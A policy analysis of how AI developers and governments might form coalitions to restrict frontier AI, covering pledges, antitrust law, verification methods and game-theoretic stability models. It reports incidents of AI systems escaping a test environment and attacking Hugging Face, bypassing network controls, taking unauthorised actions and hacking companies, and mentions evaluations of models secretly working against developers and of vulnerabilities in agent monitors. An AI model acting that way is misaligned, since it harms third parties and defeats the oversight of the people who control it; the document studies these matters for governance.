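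On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). These measures could make compliance with a later agreement easier to check, but they don't slow AI development.

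These statements are weak evidence of how the companies would behave in a coalition. A company may offer to slow down if the others do because it wants everyone to slow down, or because it is sure the others never will. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the critical technology blog Tech Trenches, calls Anthropic's June offer "a pledge that never has to be kept". Google's later behaviour gives some reason for doubt. Its leadership agreed with Amodei in September, but in November the company did not join the Paris call, which asked for actual promises.

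### The antitrust obstacle

American companies also have a legal reason not to turn such offers into an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors (the "rule of reason"), but they condemn some kinds *per se*, without considering any justification. These include agreements to limit output, and a joint pause is an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

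Felstead uses a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how the risk depends on the design. In this scheme, evaluators test new models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the first developer has dealt with the danger.

| Version of the scheme | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
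|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger the pauses | More defensible than a formal agreement, but one company's failed test still holds back another's products |
| The companies sign a formal agreement to pause | High, since a court could treat it as a plain restriction of output |

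Commitment, notification, verification and penalties for defecting would make a pause hold, but a prosecutor would also use them to prove that an agreement exists. A coalition of companies would therefore face more legal risk the better it was at preventing members from loosening their restrictions.

A safety justification might not protect companies from antitrust liability. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, but a company that lost could owe three times the damages it caused. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, a promise to slow down together looks much worse to a court than a promise to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. Existing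 protections for joint research cover such agreements only in part.

Pooling compute may carry less legal risk if members use it for safety. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists shared computing for safety work among the useful forms of cooperation and proposes legal exemptions to protect it. The simplest way to make a joint pause legal would be a law requiring every developer to stop at the same threshold, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Felstead thinks such a law is unlikely soon. He also opposes a general exemption because companies could use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

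The law helps explain why Anthropic began with embedded evaluators, which a company can let in without consulting its competitors. It also makes the companies' failure to agree hard to interpret, because a company that never intended to slow down can say its lawyers advised against an agreement. A coalition of governments wouldn't face the same difficulty, since each could order its own companies to comply.

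### Pauses after accidents

The companies' actions in the summer and autumn of 2026 are better evidence than the commitments they signed. In July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI said it had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run, the Free Press Journal reported.

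On 20 September a research model in training bypassed OpenAI's network controls and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It also halted the rollout of its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites both measures as examples of how the company is pacing its development.

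Anthropic paused some training after its models took unauthorised actions. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams temporarily stopped building new features. The reassigned teams had to meet set security standards before they could return, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Axios also stresses that neither Anthropic nor the other company it covers was stopping.

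In these episodes, the companies gave up training time and product work in a close race, without any promise that rivals would wait. OpenAI says that its new safety requirements slow the release of its models. Fortune reports that some people in the industry attributed the pauses to the employees' statement. A simpler explanation is that both companies had lost control of models in ways that could bring lawsuits and regulation. The restraint was still real, but it is a poor guide to what a developer would do if nothing had gone wrong and a rival were gaining on it.

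A held-back release is also easier to check than a pause in training. Customers can see whether OpenAI is selling GPT-6.1 Astra, but not whether its researchers are using it to build the next model. Companies can take months to disclose even accidents, and one that had deliberately broken a rule would have more reason to keep quiet. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, and only after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

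### Anthropic's November delay

The delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November differs because no accident prompted it. The company moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January. Amodei said this was to better protect the model against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems.

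Amodei called a six-week delay substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies. If Anthropic led by three months, the delay would use up nearly half of its lead. The gap between American and Chinese models is usually six to twelve months, so the same delay would use up 12 to 23 percent of it.

The 14-day wait before a new model helps build its successor is a smaller sacrifice. If a developer released a new generation every six months and could do nothing else while it waited, a two-week wait would reduce its speed by about 7 percent, and a six-week wait would slow the one generation affected by about 19 percent. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, which would reduce speed by 25 to 33 percent. The actual slowdowns would be smaller, because safety work is exempt from the 14-day rule and research with older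 models can continue. But the legal requirement he wants could still impose a tax approaching the 0.3 in the earlier example, several times the tax from the wait he has accepted alone.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. In February, Anthropic withdrew an open-ended promise to bear the disadvantages of safety measures alone, and in November it accepted a small, limited disadvantage without waiting for anyone else. The two decisions are compatible if a company will restrain itself as long as it expects to gain more than it loses.

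#### Can anyone confirm it?

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough to go ahead, and which work counts as making models more capable and which as safety work exempt from the 14-day wait. The blog adds that Amodei himself warned against trusting self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

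The best evidence that the delay is real comes from the blog. Anthropic had already told investors about it in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before its shares began trading on 19 November. The prospectus described a delay of more than a month and listed slower progress relative to competitors as a risk. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so the critic accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something.

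It is harder to tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. Better protection against theft also serves its commercial interests, and some of the work might have taken until January anyway. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the day the news broke, although index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons. The company also released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. These releases didn't break a promise, because Amodei had defined pacing as allowing time for safety, not as halting progress. But they make the delay less convincing as a sacrifice, and it isn't clear evidence of restraint.

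Anthropic's answer to the problem of trust is its embedded evaluators, who could report whether it keeps its commitments. METR, a group that tests AI models, worked inside the company from August to October. Its findings, published in November, were about the pace of AI progress, and Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Amodei has suggested an evaluator could judge which work counts as safety research, but Tech Trenches notes that he didn't say anyone would check the 14 days.

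In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. If he is right, Anthropic gave up more then than it did with the November delay, and it did so when it thought it was ahead, the situation in which its policy still requires a delay. Outsiders have only his estimate of the lead.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a less hostile view than Tech Trenches. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its short-term interests and sometimes doesn't. Its lobbying is an example of when it doesn't. In October the press obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. The bill would have let the government ask a judge to halt a model only if there was an imminent risk that it would cause more than a billion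 dollars in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The law Amodei publicly proposed six weeks later was much stricter.

### Governments

Governments have also loosened their commitments, though most were vague to begin with. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, traces this change in the G7, a group of large industrial democracies. In 2023 its members asked developers, in a code of conduct, to test their models for dangers such as biological weapons. Their 2025 statement on AI didn't contain the word "safety".

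France is the most telling case of a government loosening its position under competition. It proposed extending the European Union's AI Act to general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. About 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules, and the three argued for self-regulation so that European companies could compete in what they called "the global race of AI". In the meantime, the French start-up Mistral had raised 105 million euros, and one of its co-founders, a former French minister, had warned that the cost of compliance could kill the company. France's shift fits the finding by Roussel and colleagues that a follower may be more tempted to race than the leader.

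The American shift is harder to interpret because the government changed as well as the competition. The causes Kraus lists include rivalry with China, pressure from industry, the Trump administration's distrust of international agreements, and its suspicion that "AI safety" stands for left-wing policies. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that restrictions could paralyse a promising technology, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement. That October, the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of fear-mongering to win favourable regulation (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). By September 2026, the same administration was asking, but not requiring, companies to accept auditors.

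The United States had also started talking to China. After a summit that month, it announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither limits what either country may build. Amodei has proposed four levels of cooperation, which NDTV Profit summarises. The first is a ban on especially dangerous uses, such as developing biological weapons, followed by safety assessments before release, limits on AI that improves itself, and wider restrictions on the pace of development. The new arrangements fall short of even the first level. An earlier understanding between President Biden and Xi Jinping went further in one narrow area by covering limits on AI in decisions about nuclear weapons.

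The incident channel could still be useful. The quick explanation at Anzio kept a gas leak from looking like an attack, and a government whose AI agents had broken into foreign computers would want a similar way to explain what had happened. But because the channel depends on each side reporting its own accidents, it won't uncover a breach that one side wants to hide.

In October 2026, 20 countries and the European Union jointly called for measures to control frontier AI models. Norway and Finland led the group, which included Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates but not Britain. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes the statement as only a call to action, but also as a possible sign that such countries are learning to coordinate.

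Support for AI limits from countries other than the United States and China isn't evidence of restraint, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and would bear most of the burden. Finland had left the landmine ban only nine months before it backed AI limits, when staying in the ban meant going without a weapon it wanted. These countries' commitment to AI limits would be harder to keep if one of them had a company close to catching up with the leading developers, as France thought it had in 2023.

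## How members could check each other's restrictions

Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement are doing what they promised. Nearly 40 percent of arms control agreements have no oversight, according to AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University. A coalition with restricted AI could hardly do without oversight, because a member that loosens its restrictions keeps benefiting until its partners find out.

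### Four things to check

Partners would want to know how many AI chips a member has, what it uses them for, whether its models keep the agreed restrictions, and whether it is running a project it hasn't declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly separates checks on declared work from the search for undeclared work, which could be going on in a known data centre or a hidden one.

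Counting chips is the easiest of the four because only three companies make the special memory that AI chips need, and one company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China, leaving about 3.4 million with smaller or unknown owners. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't tell you where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 15 percent of the chips, although it looked only for large sites.

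Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, since the same chips can be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes significant challenges in confirming that a data centre isn't being used for large training runs. One reason is that better algorithms let developers do more with less compute, so a check designed for huge runs may miss a smaller run that matters just as much.

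Whether a model keeps its restrictions is harder still to check, because a developer can change them in software. A company could turn off a model's safety classifiers without changing its building or chips. Anthropic's first classifiers raised running costs by 23.7 percent, so a partner that knew how many questions the model had answered might notice that the company was using less computing power than expected. The 1 percent overhead that Anthropic expects for the next generation would make the restrictions cheaper to keep, but the difference in computing would probably be too small to distinguish from normal changes in demand.

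Some restrictions aren't visible in the computation. Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones governs what its staff do. In *Part III* of their series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) make a similar point about misuse, which often depends on what people do with a result rather than how a chip produced it. To check such rules, partners have to look at models, code and records, and talk to the people who work with them.

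Even perfect inspections of every declared data centre would not reveal a project at an undeclared site.

| Method | What it shows | Who looks | What remains unseen | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip declarations and sales records | How many chips a member owns | Partners or a joint body | What the chips do | Researchers already trace most chips; a shared register is a proposal |
| Inspected data centres | Chips on site, power use, declared work | Resident inspectors | Undeclared sites, and much of how models behave | Proposal |
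| Hardware-enabled guarantees | Claims about what a chip has run | Any partner that trusts the device | Chips without the device, and what people do with the results | Proposal, though some components exist |
| Embedded evaluators | Models, code, training data, working practices | Outside experts inside the developer | Whatever they lack the time or permission to examine | In use, voluntarily |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Signs of hidden projects and broken rules | National agencies and employees | Small projects that leave few traces | Agencies exist; a coalition's own reporting channel is a proposal |

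### Inspected data centres and MIRI's thresholds

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements, seven of which include on-site inspectors. In the arrangement they describe, members move their chips into monitored facilities. Inspectors watch through tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared computations to check the recorded results. If doubts remain, the inspectors can have the chips switched off and confirm that they stay off.

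Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be technically sufficient for chips inside the monitored facilities. They leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which may cause most of the difficulty. Switching off chips is also a last resort, because it would set back a coalition that needs them to stay ahead of a rival.

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the most detailed draft agreement. It measures training by the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs.

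| Activity | MIRI's limit |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | Banned above 10²⁴ operations |
| Further training of an existing model | Banned above 10²³ operations |
| Training that needs approval and monitoring | Above 10²² operations |
| Chips outside monitored facilities | No more than the equivalent of 16 H100s in one cluster |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the last rule would affect few private individuals. The rule supports the limits on training by making large runs very slow on unmonitored chips. At half their theoretical speed, 16 H100s would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

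Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips, and would start by checking whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its only initial members, would approve inspections of suspicious sites. The council can make new decisions only by consensus. If approving an inspection counts as such a decision, either government could block inspections on its own territory. MIRI partly makes up for this by supporting each government's independent efforts to check on the others, including with satellites.

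Some critics say the thresholds are too strict, and others say they are too loose. By late 2025 the largest training runs had used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which 16 H100s would need roughly 2,000 years to repeat. Since those runs caused no catastrophe, one could argue that a limit of 64 chips would be safe enough. But MIRI's ceiling is 1/500 of the compute those runs used, and would forbid training a model like DeepSeek-R1 again. MIRI defends the low ceiling by arguing that nobody knows what scale is dangerous, and that better algorithms will make models trained at the same scale more capable. It also calls its numbers guesses that need further study.

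Koopmanschap and Barten's work suggests that such low limits would be hard to enforce. Satellites reliably find facilities that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. MIRI's limit for an unmonitored cluster is about 600 times smaller. Other methods can find some of the facilities that satellites miss. If members track every new chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to be the first part of enforcement to fail as violations require less compute.

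NIPP (2026), an American defence policy think tank, objects to the whole approach. It argues that treating AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap is a category error, because AI is a general-purpose capability and states compete over the inputs to it. This is a good argument against using a number of operations to measure danger, but a weaker one against counting chips, because compute is one of the inputs NIPP lists.

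MIRI's thresholds suit a halt better than they suit a coalition that wants to keep its lead. MIRI's proposal would ban large new models, which avoids most of the difficulty of checking how developers build and restrict them. A coalition with an unrestricted rival would have to keep building such models, so its members would need to inspect one another's projects.

### Hardware-enabled guarantees

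Aarne and Petrie propose moving part of the inspection into the hardware. A small "guarantee processor" would sit beside each AI chip in a protected enclosure and produce claims about the chip's past and future behaviour that others could verify. A partner could then confirm remotely, for instance, that a training run stayed below an agreed size.

Members would have to trust the device, and they may not. People have long suspected the American National Security Agency, for example, of deliberately weakening two encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that members could review an open design, develop a new one together, or install two processors from mutually suspicious blocs and require their outputs to match. In their example, using two processors raises the overhead from 5 percent to 10 percent. A coalition would have to add that overhead to its safety tax.

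Members would also need to test finished devices. If they tested one in every thousand, chosen at random, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one compromised device if there were 1,000, and a 95 percent chance if there were 3,000.

Existing chips don't have the device. The world's stock of chips has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that growth continued and every new chip had the device, today's chips would make up 30 percent of the stock after one year and 9 percent after two. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that the more effective methods of checking chip use will take at least two years to develop. After two years of the same growth, the stock of chips without the device would be about eleven times as large as it is today.

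The device would help less with restrictions on a model's behaviour. To enforce them by itself, it would need a program that could tell from technical information whether any computation was dangerous, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that this is entirely feasible. As a compromise, developers could share test results that the hardware certifies as genuine. Partners would know that a model had passed a test but would still have to judge whether the test was any good.

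### Embedded evaluators

In Amodei's proposal, embedded evaluators check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications. It can still ask METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

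OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. The team will check whether training encouraged this behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect it. These questions bear much more directly on the restrictions than counting chips does.

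But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz praises the choice of groups but says they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

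Small teams can find real weaknesses. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. But OpenAI had given them access to look for faults. Finding a breach that a developer wants to hide is harder and may require reading far more material. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell, a security executive, who says that six people can't audit a frontier developer and that large banks get whole teams of examiners. Krell's firm sells security services, but his comparison of team sizes seems fair.

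Embedded evaluators may also lack independence from the developers they assess. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. The developers also choose who examines them. In a coalition, the partners could instead choose the evaluators, pay them and receive their reports directly, including unpublished passages.

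### Intelligence and whistleblowers

Governments already learn about secret weapons programmes mainly through intelligence agencies. Aarne and Petrie expect these agencies to also look for violations of an AI agreement and pass what they find to an international body, as they do with nuclear technology. The agencies could intercept communications, recruit sources and follow the people most likely to work on restricted research.

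AI research leaves fewer traces than a weapons programme. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that chips and data centres are the only inputs that take up much physical space, and that research needs relatively few chips. Agencies would therefore have a better chance of finding a large secret training project than a small group working on better algorithms.

Whistleblowers can report things that satellites can't detect, such as a restriction that someone has quietly switched off, but whether they do depends on how safe they feel. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for violating its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, but one of the dismissed employees said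 former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Employees would probably be even more afraid to report to a foreign government, so members would need to legally protect people who use the coalition's own channel.

### How fast detection has to be

In the base case of the compliance condition, a member complies only if it expects its partners to detect loosening within about 7.9 months. This assumes that detection is certain to come on a particular date. Real inspectors can miss breaches, so the time to detection depends on how often they inspect and how likely each inspection is to find one.

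Suppose inspectors come every *n* months and have a chance *h* of finding a breach at each visit. A member that is thinking of loosening its restrictions just after a visit will comply if

*h* ≥ [*g*/(*v* − *w*)] × (1 − *d*ⁿ)/*d*ⁿ

As before, the net gain *g* is 2 a month in the base case, the advantage of membership *v* − *w* is 1, and the discount factor *d* is 0.95. The last column of the table changes only the monthly benefit of loosening, from 3 to 5, which raises *g* to 4.

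| Time between inspections | Chance of detection needed at each one, base case | If loosening brings 5 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 11% | 21% |
| 3 months | 33% | 67% |
| 6 months | 72% | Even certain detection is too slow |
| 12 months | Even certain detection is too slow | Even certain detection is too slow |

Frequent inspections of modest quality therefore deter violations better than one thorough inspection a year. But they don't help if the inspectors look at the wrong thing. If a member has changed only its software and the inspectors count only chips, *h* is zero at every visit.

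The member also keeps gaining after the breach is discovered, while its partners confirm it and agree on a response. If this takes six months, monthly inspections each need a 51 percent chance of finding the breach, instead of 11 percent. Apollo's four months at OpenAI would fit within the 7.9-month limit. But if loosening brought 5 a month, the limit would fall to 4.4 months, leaving less than two weeks for Apollo to report and the partners to act.

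Even this is too slow for some restrictions. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a check gives the partners no warning if it detects a forbidden training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model. He wants monitoring during training and a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

### When an agreement based on verification is stable

Speed is also central to Aarne and Petrie's argument that a verification-based agreement would, in most circumstances, be more stable than a ruleset-based one. In a verification-based agreement, the hardware reports what chips do but doesn't stop them, so a member can still break the rules, and its partners respond when they see it. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden computations, and members can change the rules only if all or most of them sign the change.

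Their model has two blocs. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, and winning an AI race is worth *u*. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe. Let *c* be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *q* the chance that the bloc that breaks the agreement first goes on to win if there is no catastrophe. Breaking the agreement is then worth *u*(1 − *c*)*q*, and neither bloc wants to break it if

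*u*(1 − *c*)*q* < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, the agreement is stable as long as the first to defect has less than a 74 percent chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56 percent. If winning is worth 2 and the chance of catastrophe is 33 percent, the limit is about 75 percent.

Quick verification keeps *q* close to one half, because the other bloc sees the breach and can respond immediately with its own unlocked chips. With a ruleset, a bloc that freed its chips would have a higher chance of winning, because its rival's chips would still be locked. However, the verification-based agreement can collapse suddenly, with both sides holding large amounts of compute that they can immediately turn to forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie note that this danger may deter a breach, since it raises *c*.

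They make an exception for a breach that could decide the race before anyone could respond. Locked chips would protect better in that case. But if verification were close to real time, the breach would have to decide the race within hours, which they don't find plausible at present.

The 74 percent figure assumes that defeat is no better than catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie admit is probably unrealistic. If losing to the other bloc were worth half as much as keeping the agreement, the limit would fall to 61 percent. Coalition partners might mind losing to one another even less, which would weaken the deterrent, although they may also gain less from winning. The model also has no outside rival, so it leaves out the harm to members if a quarrel let such a rival take the lead.

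Members may not be able to verify every restriction quickly enough. Near-real-time verification is imaginable for what a chip is running, but much harder to imagine for whether a company's staff are respecting a waiting period or whether a model's safeguards still work. An agreement that relies on verification might therefore be stable for limits on compute but not for the restrictions that matter most.

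### When inspections expose secrets

Inspections that can catch cheating usually also create opportunities for spying. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

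Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this conflict is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state may arm in secret, and another can monitor it or respond with weapons or war. A deal requires monitoring that is likely enough to reveal cheating but does not give the monitoring state too large a military advantage.

Suppose a secret programme has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in each period, and success is always visible. If outsiders notice an unsuccessful attempt 20 percent of the time, they have a 28 percent chance of detecting the cheating in each period. If inspectors raise the 20 percent to 80, that chance rises to 82 percent, and the threat of losing the deal's benefits becomes much stronger. But the inspectors may also learn where the weapons are and how to destroy them. The monitoring state may then be better off breaking the deal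 and using that information. Sometimes no level of access gives the monitoring state enough assurance without leaving the inspected state too vulnerable.

Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three periods. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France wouldn't accept limits on Germany without inspections. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor for itself.

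For AI, chips are the closest equivalent of large warships. A partner can count them to learn something about a country's strength without learning how to build its models. Daley compares a data centre to a missile silo, because it is large and hard to move, and to a fermenter that can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, because it may do innocent and forbidden work side by side. Some of that work may be for the military or intelligence services. Checking a model's restrictions is even more intrusive, because the code, training data and records that reveal a breach may also be a developer's most valuable secrets.

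Companies already have this problem with their evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI worried that embedded evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Anthropic says that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it keeps the right to approve reports from new ones. The concern has some basis, since METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026, although it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

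One reply is that better technology can prove compliance without revealing anything else. Aarne and Petrie stress that users of a chip with their device would know exactly what they were proving to others and could refuse. Daley calls the general requirement "filterability", and wants the inspected side to be able to audit what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He points to recent work that measured and reduced leaks of other information in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that these methods would withstand a determined state. Better analysis can also make spying easier. A series of harmless-looking reports might reveal how often a company runs experiments, especially if a rival combined them with satellite images and hiring data.

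Members could also settle for less intrusive checks. A second article by AMC Insights (2026) finds that the less intrusive arms control measures, such as monitoring requirements, transfer most easily to AI. CNAS (2022), an American think tank, accepts that transparency can expose weaknesses but observes that states have sometimes restrained themselves anyway, even in total war. Britain and Germany did not use gas against each other in the Second World War, although no inspectors were checking. But a gas attack is much easier to notice than a partner removing a restriction inside its own data centre.

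Allies should find the conflict easier to manage than enemies do. Canada has little reason to fear that French inspectors are choosing targets for an attack. It would mostly fear losing commercial secrets, and contracts and security checks can reduce that fear. A coalition that included both the United States and China would be much more like the Cold War cases. Its members might well agree to count chips but leave the restrictions inside their models unchecked, much as the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground tests.

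## Side payments and the threat of exclusion

Frequent inspections deter a member because they shorten the time it can benefit from loosening its restrictions. A coalition can also increase what the member would lose by loosening them. It can give money, chips, access to AI models or protection to members that comply, and exclude those that don't. States have tried both in environmental treaties, military coalitions and export controls. The United States already rewards its partners with chips and models, though not for restricting their AI.

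### Agreements that enforce themselves

No court can force a state to keep an international agreement, so keeping it has to be in each member's interest. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models how much countries can achieve under that condition. In this kind of model, an agreement is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

A paper published by the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, works through one of Barrett's examples. Ten identical countries pollute a shared environment. Each unit of pollution prevented is worth 10 to every country, but a country's costs rise with the square of the amount it prevents. A country acting alone prevents 40 units. Countries that sign an agreement choose what is best for them as a group, so each prevents 80 units if there are two of them, 120 if there are three, and so on.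 The others still prevent 40 each and benefit from the signatories' extra reductions at no cost.

| Countries in the agreement | What each member gets | What it would get by leaving | Total for all ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 3,800 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 4,600 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 6,200 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 32,600 | 200,000 |

A country gains nothing by leaving a three-country agreement but gains 600 by leaving a four-country one, so the agreement stops at three countries. Without any agreement, the ten countries would get 38,000 in total. The three signatories achieve only about 12 percent of what full cooperation would add to that total.

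A country that leaves is penalized, because the remaining members then prevent less pollution. If one country leaves an agreement among all ten, each of the other nine prevents 360 units of pollution instead of 400. The threat is believable because the nine do best by cutting back in this way. But it isn't severe enough to stop a country from leaving, because the country loses 7,200 from the extra pollution and saves 19,800 in costs.

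If the pollution is more harmful, the countries could gain more by working together, but the stable number of signatories is still three. It is also three if there are 100 countries, and the agreement then achieves about 0.1 percent of the possible gain. In another version of the model, where the benefits of prevention level off, many countries may sign. But if the problem involves a large number of countries, this happens only when full cooperation would add very little to what they would do anyway. A long list of signatories can therefore be a sign that an agreement requires little.

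Barrett's 1994 article reaches the same pessimistic conclusion about large groups using a repeated game, in which countries can punish one another later. The punishment has to be one that the other countries would still want to carry out when the time came, instead of forgiving the offender and starting again. That requirement is hard for a compute coalition to meet, because the coalition could lose its lead by expelling a large member and so has a strong reason to forgive that member.

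In other ways a compute coalition has better prospects than the ten polluters. Only a few countries have much compute or make the equipment for it, and small groups do better in these models. The owners of chips and models can also withhold them, whereas nobody can keep clean air from a country that didn't help reduce pollution. But a country that leaves a compute coalition may join a rival one, which a polluter leaving an agreement doesn't usually do. If the remaining members respond to an exit by relaxing their own restrictions, as they might to regain their lead, they punish themselves along with the country that left.

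### What payments can add

Suppose membership is worth 5, 3 and 1 to a coalition's three members, and leaving is worth 3, 2 and 2. The third member would do better by leaving, but if the other two pay it 1 to stay, it no longer gains by leaving. They can afford this because together they are 3 better off inside the coalition than outside it.

But payments only move value from one member to another. If a rival's progress raises the three members' outside options to 4, 3 and 3, they need at least 10 in total to stay, but the coalition is worth only 9. At least one member will do better by leaving, however they divide it. The coalition would have to become more valuable, make leaving less attractive, or continue with fewer members.

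A payment can also persuade a member not to loosen its restrictions in secret. In the base case of the compliance condition, a member that expects to be detected after 12 months loosens its restrictions, because membership is worth only 1 a month more than leaving and would have to be worth 1.7 more to deter it. A payment of about 0.7 a month would make up the difference, provided the partners stop paying when they discover a breach. The table shows how quickly the required payment rises when detection is slower or the temptation is greater.

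| Detection time | Monthly payment needed, base case | If loosening brings 5 a month instead of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None | 0.4 |
| 12 months | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| 18 months | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 24 months | 3.8 | 8.7 |

In the five-member example, the added danger from a breach is a combined loss of 4 a month for the other four members. They would pay 0.7 to prevent the breach, but a payment of 8.7 would exceed their loss from it. Side payments can therefore make up for slow inspections only up to a limit.

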